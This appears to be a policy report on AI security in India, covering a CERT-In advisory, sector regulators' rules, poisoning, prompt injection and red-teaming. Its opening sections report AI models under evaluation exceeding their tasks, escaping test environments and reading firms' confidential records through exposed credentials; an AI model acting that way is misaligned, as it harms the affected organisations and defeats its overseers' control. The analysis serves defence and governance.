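On 15 October 2026, CERT-In issued an advisory called "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" (CIAD-2026-0049) and rated it critical. It concerns incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent", according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026).

AI developers told CERT-In that, during research and evaluation on the internet, their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and accessed the live systems of Indian organisations. The models read business records that included personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configurations and public code, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions. None of the organisations had noticed the access, and in every case the developer found it in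 an internal review and disclosed it, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026).

To a server, an intruder with a valid key looks like the key's owner. The server accepts the key and returns the records, which doesn't trigger alarms for failed logins or malicious software. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis made much the same point in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026). Acronis sells protection against such intrusions, but his explanation fits what CERT-In described. To catch the agent, a firm would have to notice unusual use of a known key, such as requests for thousands of records at night from a data centre that no employee uses.

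CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims and, according to Mint (2026), did not disclose the scale of the breaches or the amount of data involved. Most of what is publicly known about the victims comes from an unnamed senior official quoted in The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The official said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the affected organisations were in IT services and finance. In one case, agents working with information from an American company reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida that had done backend work for that company. In another, agents found an Indian enterprise's passwords stored in plain text. The official called the damage relatively limited because the developers had raised the alarm in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and the ministry did not respond to the newspaper's request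 for comment.

CERT-In found the other incidents through its own monitoring. In a financially motivated campaign, criminals had used publicly available attack tools built around AI agents against Indian organisations. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, and several agents ran in parallel. Victims who had fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days.

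### An AI attacker and ordinary weaknesses

None of these accounts describes an attacker altering a model's weights, training data or inputs. The weaknesses CERT-In listed would have been familiar before language models existed: keys in source code, forgotten interfaces still open to the internet, payment keys in plain text, unpatched software, and administrators' pages without a second login step. But the agency said AI exploited them "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers" (quoted in Aryan (2026), *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation*). The Indian Express' headline, *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, is more dramatic, but an agent with a working key may not need to get around a firewall.

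The criminal campaign was clearly an attack using AI. The test incidents are harder to classify, because nobody had told the agents to enter an Indian company's systems. The developers had failed to confine their models, and similar failures had happened before. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported three cases in which a configuration error had exposed real systems to its models during security exercises, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear from CERT-In's published account whether the Indian incidents overlap with cases the companies had already disclosed, so adding the figures could count some incidents twice.

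The classification makes no practical difference to the Noida firm, which has to replace the exposed keys, delete them from old versions of its code and cut back permissions, whoever or whatever used them. CERT-In also advised treating the whole environment as compromised until forensic staff have cleared it. It advised developers to block an AI agent's internet access except where the task needs it, and to enforce the block in the network itself instead of relying on instructions to the model. Developers should also make a run stop automatically if the agent accesses someone else's system or finds someone else's credentials. These limits work even when the model misbehaves, as restricted permissions do for the pension assistant.

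It is unclear who should pay for the test incidents. Policy experts told Mint that the law may not settle whether to penalise the company that made an agent, the team that operated it, or both. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act seems the most likely route to compensation, but a victim would have to persuade the authorities that a company is responsible for access that its staff did not order or expect.

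### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Indian officials worried that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in the software that Indian banks run. Anthropic had judged the model too risky for wide release. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman chaired a meeting about the risk to banks, and the government opened talks with Anthropic's leadership, according to The Indian Express. On 26 April, CERT-In issued an advisory on attacks driven by frontier AI. It told organisations to apply critical patches within 24 hours and to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours.

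The advisory warned about a capability and reported no attack on an Indian bank. It concerned the banks' ordinary software, not their AI models. The October incidents required much less skill than officials had feared, because an agent that finds a password in public code does not need to exploit an unknown flaw.

CERT-In's blueprint of 25 May recognised that attackers were using autonomous agents, according to JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026). Mint overlooked this when it called the October advisory India's first official acknowledgement of the threat that AI agents pose to cybersecurity. The October advisory added confirmed Indian cases.

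### Why the official total is no guide

CERT-In handled over 29.44 lakh (2.944 million) cyber incidents in 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026). The summary does not break this total down by type, so it can't be used to measure how exposed Indian AI systems are. In its annual reports for earlier years, the agency counted network scans and vulnerable services as incidents, alongside successful intrusions. If 300 of the 2025 incidents had been attacks on AI systems, a tenfold increase in those attacks would have raised the total by less than 0.1%.

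Counts that specialise in AI have a different fault, which is that they can include warnings as well as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its entries for India include *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), which covers the April advisory. According to the entry's machine-written summary, no specific incidents were reported. Raju and Ravindran had already cautioned that this kind of automated collection is prone to wrong labels.

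Even an accurate list of failures would not show which ones were attacks. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said that incident monitoring had no "notion of causality", according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). An entry for a failing fraud detector would therefore not settle whether the cause was a malfunction or an attack, the question Nath of the NSCS had raised. A bank that suspects an attack also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. When CERT-In withholds the names, other customers of the same supplier cannot tell whether to check their own systems.

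### The six-hour duty

CERT-In's directions of 28 April 2022 require organisations to report specified categories of cyber incident within six hours. One category, listed in an annex, covers attacks, or malicious or suspicious activity, affecting systems, software and applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. Tampering with a bank's fraud labels would appear to fit this wording, as would a campaign of crafted payments, although a bank might reasonably record the latter as ordinary card fraud. CERT-In's audit guidelines of November 2026 apply the same deadline to reportable AI incidents, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*.

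NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* points out that the reporting period starts when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it. The firms in the October cases therefore had nothing to report until the AI developers' disclosures reached them. If a bank's model is poisoned, the period may never start, because the bank may not realise it has been attacked.

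It is also unclear how far the reporting duty binds the developers. On 21 September 2026, IT ministry sources said that an obligation to report such incidents already existed, and that the ministry was tightening the norms, the timeframe and the content of reports (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)). Three weeks later, however, CERT-In described the developers' disclosures as voluntary. The two statements are compatible if the duty falls on the Indian organisation whose system the agent entered and not on a foreign company running a test elsewhere. In that case, CERT-In's advice that developers should promptly notify it and the victim would go beyond what the directions clearly require.

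Fast reporting helps when an attack is spreading. According to NewsDrum's *AI making phishing attempts more targeted* (2025), CERT-In's director general, Sanjay Bahl, credited six-hour reporting with helping the agency warn others during the cyberattacks that accompanied Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025. Speed is less useful for data poisoning, where the damage may be a year old and engineers may need weeks to find the cause. A short first report followed by a full technical one would suit these cases better. CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days, so a firm that keeps only the minimum may have deleted the record of who changed a training file by the time anyone suspects a problem with the model.

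### The proposed incident database

Geetha Raju and Balaraman Ravindran of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras argue that CERT-In's reporting rules are insufficient for AI because AI failures can cause harm without any cyberattack, as when a benefits system wrongly rejects a group of applicants. Their October 2025 discussion paper proposes an independent ombudsman to oversee a national database of AI incidents. The database would be federated, with regional and sectoral bodies holding their own records and the national database able to query them.

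Developers and operators of high-risk systems would have to report incidents, while others could do so voluntarily. Citizens could report anonymously and in regional languages, through a website or a messaging service such as WhatsApp. Software would also gather cases from news reports, court filings and red-teaming reports. Analysts would verify each report, assess its severity and publish a note. For personal data breaches caused by AI, the paper suggests a 72-hour deadline, in line with the data protection rules.

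Raju and Ravindran recommend starting the database with a closed group of trusted organisations and perhaps one sector. It would at first only collect reports of incidents and might later gain powers to regulate. They concede that India had no risk classification to determine who must report. In January 2026 the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser also proposed a national database, with reports from public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society (Aryan, 2026, *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents*).

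Incident reporting would help with attacks on AI mainly by letting analysts compare reports. Suppose three banks buy a fraud model from one supplier and all three begin to miss more fraud in July. Each bank might blame its own customers' habits, but an analyst who saw all three reports would ask the supplier what changed in June. This works only if banks report failures they cannot explain. The proposed form would allow such reports because it accepts near misses and incidents of undetermined status, and it includes questions for technical reporters about the model and its training data.

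The paper's definition of an incident is very broad, however, and includes deepfakes, misinformation, bias, environmental harm and damage to reputations. Citizens will report deepfakes far more often than corrupted training labels, which they cannot see, so a small team of analysts could spend most of its time on deepfakes. The database would need a separate category for suspected attacks on models, and staff who can test whether they are real. It would also overlap with CERT-In, whose directions already cover such attacks, so a bank should be able to satisfy both bodies with one report.

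### Hidden attacks or ordinary failures

This record may mean that attacks on AI in India are happening undetected. The October advisory lends some support to this reading. If organisations failed to notice strangers reading their files, which can at least leave a trace in a log, they are unlikely to notice a few hundred altered labels.

Silence, though, is compatible with very different numbers of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers poison ten Indian models in a year, that each victim has a 10% chance of finding out, and that half of those who find out tell the public. The chance that no case becomes public is

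(1 − 0.1 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

With 100 poisoned models, the chance that no case is published falls to 0.6%. But if only one victim in a hundred discovers the attack, the chance for the same number of attacks is 61%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for Indian organisations, so the lack of published cases cannot show whether attacks are rare.

The other reading is that Indian organisations should repair their ordinary security first. Direct evidence supports this, since CERT-In traced every recent agent-driven incident it had observed to conventional lapses. The repairs are well understood, many are cheap, and they also protect AI systems. As far as CERT-In has disclosed, the developers' agents only read records, but an intruder with an exposed key that allowed writing could relabel a bank's fraud data or replace a model's weights file.

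For most organisations, the second reading is the better guide to what to spend money on first. A small company that uses a commercial chatbot to draft letters gains more from removing passwords from its code than from searching for backdoors. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that need no intrusion, such as a deepfake, a planted web page or a crafted payment. A bank or public service that uses a model to decide who gets in or who gets paid also has to test that model.

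Some of this testing is affordable. In the earlier example, someone relabelled 200 fraudulent payments as genuine in a table of 100,000. If investigators recheck 300 payments chosen at random, they have a 45% chance of including at least one of the 200. If they recheck 1,500, the chance is about 95%. They will also find honest mistakes, so they should check whether the false labels cluster around one merchant or one employee.

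## Rules and tests in finance, telecom and the armed forces

No single Indian authority sets the rules for every sector, and whether a bank tests its models against attackers depends partly on what its regulator asks for. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises lenders, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises brokers, exchanges and funds. Telecom operators answer to a government department and a separate regulator. The armed forces test their own systems.

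### What lenders told the Reserve Bank

The RBI announced a committee on responsible AI in December 2024 and published its findings in August 2025. The *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), named after its "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence", draws on two RBI surveys from the first half of 2025. The larger survey covered 612 institutions with close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, about 21%, were using or developing AI. The share was 27% among non-bank finance companies and zero among the smallest urban co-operative banks.

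Most respondents relied on fixed rules or moderately complex models. Customer support accounted for 15.6% of the 583 applications in use or under development, credit decisions for 13.7% and cybersecurity for 10.6%. The table shows how many of the 127 institutions reported each safeguard, calculated from the published percentages.

| Safeguard | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | 37% | 47 |
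| Checks for bias during development | 35% | 44 |
| A person involved in decisions | 28% | 36 |
| Monitoring for drift | 21% | 27 |
| Audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Tools that help explain a model's output | 15% | 19 |
| Regular audits | 14% | 18 |
| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% | 18 |

The committee does not report how many lenders had ever done adversarial testing, in which they try to deceive their own models. Retraining corrects drift, but every new batch of data is another opportunity for poisoning, and most of the institutions could not trace where their training data had come from. The survey answers are self-reported and date from early 2025, and adoption has probably grown since.

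### Poisoning, red teaming and incident reports

The committee distinguishes attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. In its example of data poisoning, a fraud-detection model learns from manipulated transactions to treat fraud as legitimate. In its example of prompt injection, a routine customer query contains a hidden command to authorise a transfer. The committee also covers adversarial inputs and attempts to recover customers' data from a model. It does not estimate how often any of these attacks happen or succeed.

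The committee says existing RBI cybersecurity rules cover such attacks only "in a limited way". It suggests adding model poisoning and adversarial attacks to banks' risk assessments under the RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework. For fraud detection, however, it suggests adding regular tests for accuracy and bias. Such tests can miss how easy a model is to evade, as the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues showed.

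The proposal on red teaming comes closer to what is needed. It would have lenders sort their AI systems by risk. A program that summarises documents would be low-risk, a chatbot or a fraud detector that gives a preliminary opinion would be medium-risk, and a system that approves loans or moves customers' money would be high-risk. Medium- and high-risk systems would undergo red teaming at least every six months, and low-risk ones before deployment. Major updates and newly found weaknesses would require further tests, and auditors and supervisors would see the findings.

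Six months is a long time in payment fraud, so a bank also needs to look for attacks between tests. The committee suggests that people check a sample of AI decisions, perhaps 1%, to catch a model that is failing silently. At a bank that scores a million payments a day, this would mean 10,000 checks. At three minutes each they would take 500 hours, or the working day of more than 60 people. If 20 fraudulent payments got through each day, the sample would include at least one of them on

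1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as fraud. A bank could save effort by sampling payments to new recipients more heavily.

The committee also wants financial regulators to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, such as criminals learning to evade a fraud-detection model. Balaraman Ravindran, who co-wrote the proposal for a national incident database, was one of the committee's eight members. A lender would have to compensate any customer who lost money, but a first failure would not automatically lead to full supervisory action if the lender had followed the safeguards, disclosed the incident and corrected the fault. Repeated breaches or gross negligence would end this leniency.

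Leniency makes sense for attacks on models, because a bank has little reason to investigate a drop in performance if doing so may lead to a penalty. It could also weaken the incentive to test before the first failure, which may be the most expensive one, but the committee partly addresses this by making regular red teaming a condition of leniency. Supervisors would then need to judge whether the red team made a serious attempt or only ran a few old attacks to meet the requirement.

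Another proposal would have each lender keep an inventory of its AI systems and their suppliers. Regulators would combine anonymised information from these inventories to help determine how far the banking system depends on shared models. If forty banks used the same vendor's fraud model, the Reserve Bank would know before an attacker found a payment pattern that worked on all of them.

### What the Bank adopted in December 2026

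The committee could only make recommendations. The Reserve Bank of India turned some of them into draft guidance on model risk, which it released for comment on 24 June 2026 (RBI, 2026). Institutions would classify each model by its financial impact, its complexity and, for AI, how much it decides by itself, according to the *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body.

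The draft would require lenders to test third-party AI models with abnormal inputs, manipulation attempts and adversarial conditions, according to Business Standard's *RBI's AI risk framework to strengthen governance, oversight of AI models*. Customer-facing systems would need protection against prompt injection and a limit on how long they retain earlier conversation. Such a limit can stop an instruction planted in one session from affecting the next.

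The final version of 3 December 2026 is less strict. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that it is, in its own words, "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no date for compliance. Each institution writes its own policy, which its board must approve. The Bank declined to prescribe standard templates for validation, vendor contracts or kill switches, the controls for shutting a model down. In exceptional circumstances, a lender may deploy a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals. The Bank also dropped a proposed requirement to keep records for ten years. This could make a poisoned model harder to investigate if the lender deletes its training records before anyone suspects a problem.

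After the changes, a lender is still responsible for a model's results, even if a vendor built the model and refuses to explain it. The lender should also arrange independent validation when the vendor has supplied its own certificate, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the board's risk management committee approves high-risk models, but Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that a committee of senior managers does.

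According to Kumari, a lender that can't see a vendor's design or training data may compare the model's output with a benchmark, run the model on past cases, and check whether its output is stable and robust. Running past cases cannot reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. A stability check may be more useful if the tester searches for harmful changes instead of making random ones.

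The final definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based systems that use no statistical or similar techniques. Some of what many Indian lenders call AI will therefore fall outside the main guidance, though Mint notes that they still need appropriate risk management for such tools if they are material to the business. The exclusion is reasonable for adversarial testing, since an engineer can read a rule and see what would get past it. A bank that combines rules with a trained model should still test them together.

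The guidance therefore sets expectations but no fixed duty to test a model by attacking it before use. Supervisors can still ask a bank what testing it has done, and EconoTimes reports that the RBI may add further requirements for AI.

### SEBI's short, binding rule

SEBI's main rule on AI is much shorter than the RBI's guidance, and it is binding. In February 2025 SEBI amended its regulations to make any intermediary that uses AI, whether built in-house or bought, solely responsible for the security of investors' data, the output it relies on and compliance with the law. Since 2019 SEBI has also required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report the AI they use and their safeguards against abnormal behaviour.

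Neither rule names an attack or prescribes a test. In a June 2025 consultation paper, SEBI proposed that firms test AI in a separate environment before using it with investors and monitor it afterwards. It proposed lighter duties for purely internal tools.

A trading model that uses news as input is exposed to anyone who can plant a false report. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices dropped for a few minutes. Many observers blamed automated trading for the speed of the fall. If an Indian broker's model acted on a similar report, SEBI's rule would make the broker responsible for the trades. The broker would have to work out its own way to test for this problem beforehand.

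This kind of responsibility encourages firms to be careful when losses are visible and traceable to the model. It works less well when a model is stolen or subtly poisoned, because the firm may never connect the loss with its cause, so required tests would help in those cases.

### Spam flags and telecom operators

Telecom operators use AI to plan and optimise networks, predict maintenance needs and control fraud, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*. In the same article, Anil Kumar Lahoti, chairman of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), raises concerns about how such systems work and their possible effects on millions of users. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* reports that operators block about 400 million spam calls a day. If one in a thousand of those calls were genuine, the filters would block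 400,000 wanted calls daily.

A spam filter typically checks how often a number calls, how long the calls last and how many people it reaches. Spammers can evade it by spreading their calls over more SIM cards or making some calls last longer. If a caller falsifies the number that appears on the recipient's phone, a filter that relies on that number may flag an innocent subscriber.

Being wrongly flagged as a spammer may soon have greater consequences. On 27 February 2026 TRAI directed operators to share their AI systems' spam data within hours on a common ledger and to act against suspected spammers even if nobody had complained. Operators had 30 days to comply, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform* (2026). The directions do not require them to block suspected numbers. Draft regulations described in PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes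 disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026) would go further and disconnect all of a violator's connections, including any that he had not misused.

Sharing flags between operators makes it harder for a spammer to start again with another operator. It also spreads mistaken flags, particularly if operators train their models on one another's flags. A subscriber should therefore be able to challenge a flag before losing every connection, and the ledger should record which operator's system raised it.

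TRAI's directions bind the operators but do not require them to test the filters against attackers. In 2023 TRAI recommended self-regulation for low-risk uses of AI and stricter obligations for high-risk ones, according to Digital Watch's summary. Draft guidelines dated 30 October 2026 cover operators' accountability for AI, including systems they buy from vendors, but impose no duties while in draft. The most relevant binding rules are the government's 2024 telecom cybersecurity rules, which require operators to report security incidents within six hours of learning of them. Like CERT-In's deadline, this one does not help if nobody notices that an attack has made a model err.

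### Measuring the robustness of a spam filter

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, writes standards for telecom equipment. In 2023 it published a voluntary standard for assessing whether AI systems are fair. An assessor judges the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, then tests the system against them. TEC has also developed a standard for assessing and rating robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile.

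The same sequence suits a spam filter. In an invented example, an assessor decides that the main risk is a spammer with several SIM cards and requires at least 90% accuracy in every test. She collects data on 1,000 spam numbers and 1,000 genuine ones.

| Test | Spam numbers caught | Genuine numbers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 950 | 990 | 97% |
| Random errors in the call records | 930 | 980 | 95.5% |
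| Spammers spread calls over five SIMs | 400 | 990 | 69.5% |

The attack success rate counts only the spammers that the filter had caught before they changed their behaviour:

(950 − 400) / 950 ≈ 58%.

The filter fails the third test by a wide margin. Averaging the three accuracies would give a rating of about 87%, which looks close to a pass. The assessor should therefore publish the worst result beside any overall rating.

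The result also depends on what the assessors allow the attacker to do. In most of India, one person can hold up to nine mobile connections, so a test that allows only five SIMs is too lenient. An organised gang may have hundreds of SIMs registered in other people's names. Two filters' ratings are comparable only if the assessors allowed the attackers the same number of SIMs and attempts.

TEC's standards generally bind a supplier only if the government makes them part of mandatory certification or a buyer puts them into a contract. An operator could immediately start using its contracts to require vendors to disclose each test result and the limits on the simulated attacker.

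### The armed forces' framework

India's Ministry of Defence presented 75 AI products in July 2022, for uses including surveillance, logistics, maintenance, speech analysis and autonomous systems. On 17 October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework and guidelines for the armed forces. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the ministry's research agency, developed the framework.

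The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It sets out criteria for developers to use when building a system and for evaluators to use when assessing it. Attacks by adversaries fall mainly under the first two principles.

An evaluator could test the reliability of a drone that looks for vehicles by comparing its model's performance over desert, snow and forest. Testing robustness would require simulated attacks, such as putting printed patterns on vehicle roofs and flying over them at several heights without telling the operator where they are. The evaluator could also examine who can alter the training images or load new weights onto the drone. Transparency might mean showing the officer which part of the image produced an alert, to help them decide whether to believe the model. Fairness and privacy matter less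 for vehicle recognition, but they matter a great deal for face recognition at a checkpoint.

The services can enforce the framework through orders and purchase contracts, although it is not a statute. The armed forces do not appear to have published any test results under it, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have rejected a system that failed its tests.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who read in a report that the model misses vehicles with a certain pattern at 300 metres would know to paint that pattern on its own vehicles. Even a list of the test conditions could reveal where the army expects to use the drone. India's Right to Information Act reflects these concerns. It exempts information that would harm national security, and a separate exemption covers most of DRDO's work.

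Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests were hard enough. If a drone's model passed 30 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 10%. Someone told only that the model had passed would not know this. DRDO also develops military AI, so it may be assessing products from its own laboratories against criteria it wrote.

Outsiders could assess the systems without publishing their findings. The ministry could give university researchers security clearance, or have an armed service that didn't order the system run the attacks. It could also publish how many systems it tested and how many it sent back, without naming them. The Pentagon's test office has long released an unclassified annual report on American weapons and kept the sensitive details in classified versions. Such a summary would give Parliament some idea of whether the tests ever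 block a system, though it would not prove that a particular drone is safe.

### Whether a model can be critical information infrastructure

Section 70 of the Information Technology Act lets the government declare a computer resource a "protected system" if it directly or indirectly affects critical information infrastructure. Once the declaration appears in the official gazette, anyone who gains or attempts unauthorised access to the system faces up to ten years in prison, compared with three for most other computer offences under the Act. Rules from 2018 require the system's owner to appoint a chief information security officer, set up a steering committee and monitor the system for attacks.

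An AI model can qualify because the Act defines a computer resource to include data and software, and a weights file is data that software uses. The Act's requirement of debilitating harm is harder to meet. A single bank's fraud model would probably not meet it, since the bank could fall back on written rules for a few days.

The case for protecting a model is stronger when banks share it. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, offers all banks a fraud-monitoring service that uses AI to raise alerts and decline payments, according to government replies in Parliament. If many banks rely on it, an attacker who learned to evade it could use the same method against customers across the country. In 2022 the government declared certain systems of NPCI, ICICI Bank and HDFC Bank to be protected. The notice covers a model only if its wording extends to the servers where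 the model runs.

Legal protection for Aadhaar's systems depends partly on where they are located. A 2015 notice protects UIDAI's central identity database and related assets at the authority's own locations. It probably covers a face-matching model on UIDAI's servers, but probably not a liveness model on a customer's phone or a bank's server. The part of the face check that an attacker can most easily study may therefore have weaker legal protection.

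Designation would help most against theft and tampering, because both require access that the owner has not allowed. It is less clear whether designation would help against crafted inputs. The Act defines access broadly enough to include communicating with a computer, so a fraudulent payment might count, but the owner lets every customer communicate with the system in the same way. A court would have to decide whether that permission covers a payment designed to deceive the model. A designated system still needs adversarial tests, because neither the longer prison sentence nor the extra monitoring would make the model more robust.

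### Sector rules or a common standard

The table compares the sectors, with finance divided between its two regulators because their rules differ so much.

| Sector | What AI does | Attacks the authority names | What it requires or proposes | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Customer support, credit decisions, fraud detection | Poisoning, adversarial inputs, prompt injection, extraction of data and models | Board policy, independent validation, human oversight; the 2025 committee proposed red teaming every six months | The December 2026 text is guidance without a deadline |
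| Securities | Trading, advice, surveillance | None in the 2025 rule | Firms answer for AI output and data security, and report the AI they use | Yes, but without a prescribed test |
| Telecom | Network management, spam and fraud control | Mainly spam and fraud against users; TEC addresses hostile inputs through robustness | Sharing of spam flags, incident reports, a robustness assessment | Directions and incident rules bind; TEC's standards generally do so only through certification or contract |
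| Armed forces | Surveillance, logistics, autonomous systems | Attacks by an adversary, in general terms | Assessment against five principles | Through internal orders and contracts; results are secret |

Sector rules have an advantage in testing because attackers in each sector face different limits. A card fraudster may lose the card after a failed attempt, a spammer can buy more SIMs, and an army may spend years studying a captured drone. A single test for all three sectors would be too weak for the drone or needlessly expensive for the spam filter. The RBI committee similarly notes that experts consider laws covering every use of AI consistent but less able to allow for differences between sectors.

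One argument for a common standard is that the same company may sell the same language model to a bank, a telecom operator and an army supply depot. All three need to know where the model came from, whether the file has changed, and how many prompt injections were attempted and how many succeeded. If each buyer asks for this in a different format, the supplier has to prepare three sets of paperwork and the buyers can't compare their results. The depot may also never hear about a weakness that the bank finds.

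ETSI, a European standards body, has issued both industry-specific and general documents on AI security. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) covers telecom. ETSI's baseline security standard covers AI models and systems in general and applies to everyone from vendors to operators, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*.

India could divide the work in a similar way. A common standard would cover the parts that vary little between sectors, such as records of a model's origin, signed files, the vocabulary for attacks and the form for reporting them. Sector authorities would decide what a realistic attacker can do and how much failure is acceptable. Suppliers might treat the common minimum as all they need to do. Regulators can reduce this risk by refusing to accept a certificate as a substitute for the sector's own attack tests,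 much as the RBI already expects lenders to validate a certified model independently.

A common standard would also cover failures that cross from one sector to another. In the Ahmedabad case, UIDAI, the telecom operator and the lender could each have passed a test of its own system even if no one had tested the whole sequence, from face check to loan application. Neither the RBI's guidance nor TRAI's directions apply to hospitals, whose security Nath, of the National Security Council Secretariat, considered immature, so they would benefit from a common standard too.

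## National guidelines, security audits and the proposed AI law

A task force that SETS convened under the Principal Scientific Adviser's office set out a plan for a common Indian AI security standard in a report dated July 2020. The report has separate chapters on using AI for cyber security and on securing AI itself. It sorts attacks on AI by motive into four types, which roughly correspond to deceiving a model (integrity), disabling it (availability), copying it (replication) and extracting its data (confidentiality).

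The proposed ₹635 crore programme also included a central research node, standards in both fields and about 200 fellowships for doctoral and master's students. It would have finished in 2025 if it had started immediately. AIKosh is now a general national repository of datasets, but the task force wanted data for security research, including attacks captured on decoy computers. Nath said in February 2026 that India did not yet have frameworks for assessing whether an AI system is secure, so the national test bed, if it had been built by then, had not produced a test that buyers could use.

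### The 2025 guidelines and the Safety Institute

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to draft guidelines on governing AI, and the India AI Governance Guidelines followed in November. In the text released by the Press Information Bureau, the committee adapted seven principles from the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI report. Under the last principle, AI systems should be secure and robust, detect anomalies and give early warning of harm. The overview lists the risks of AI as malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It does not list attacks on AI systems separately, though a poisoned fraud model could fall under malicious use or threats to national security.

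The committee wants an Indian risk assessment framework based on empirical evidence of harm. This makes sense for deepfake fraud, because victims complain to the police. But India has almost no confirmed cases of poisoned or stolen models, and few organisations look for them. A framework based on recorded harm would rank these attacks near the bottom even if they were common. Regulators could correct for this by also counting the attacks that red teams carry out successfully in tests.

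The IndiaAI Safety Institute does research, drafts standards and conducts safety testing. Sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement, so the institute could show that a bank's model is easy to deceive but could not order the bank to fix it.

Outside teams do some of the research. In October 2025 the IndiaAI Mission chose five projects from more than 400 proposals. In one, the company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad are to build a penetration-testing tool for language models and other generative AI. In another, IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic directorate are working on deepfake and forged-signature detectors that also resist adversarial inputs. Three of the five projects concern deepfakes.

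An earlier round of eight projects included work at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. The technique could eventually make a poisoned model cheaper to repair, if the developer knows which examples to remove.

### The Blueprint's chapter on AI systems

Most of CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) is about ordinary weaknesses that attackers can find faster with AI. Section 12, however, covers the AI systems an organisation runs itself. It has 16 headings, and the table groups the most relevant measures by the attack they address.

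| Attack or failure | What CERT-In recommends | What each organisation has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Check and clean outside inputs, restrict what the AI may do, test it with attacks | How many attacks to try, and how many may succeed |
| Poisoning and tampering | Verify a model's origin and integrity, prevent unauthorised changes, keep version records | What to do if the developer does not disclose the training data |
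| Theft of a model or its data | Control access, secure the interfaces, monitor queries | Where to cap queries and outgoing traffic |
| An agent that exceeds its task | Set boundaries and permissions, log its activity, provide an emergency shutdown | How quickly the shutdown has to work |

An organisation that followed these measures would be better protected than most, but CERT-In's guidance on software flaws is far more exact. It recommends that organisations address actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours, where feasible, and critical flaws in important internal systems within three days. It sets no timetable for dealing with a model found to be poisoned. The closest guidance covers flaws that have no patch, for which CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting access or switching off the feature. A bank that suspects its fraud model has been poisoned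 could similarly fall back on its written rules while it investigates.

The suggested schedule is ambitious. An organisation would list its AI systems between days 8 and 30 and run adversarial tests and model-integrity checks between days 31 and 60. A large hospital may need longer than that just to find out which of its purchased products contain a model.

### The audit guidelines of November 2026

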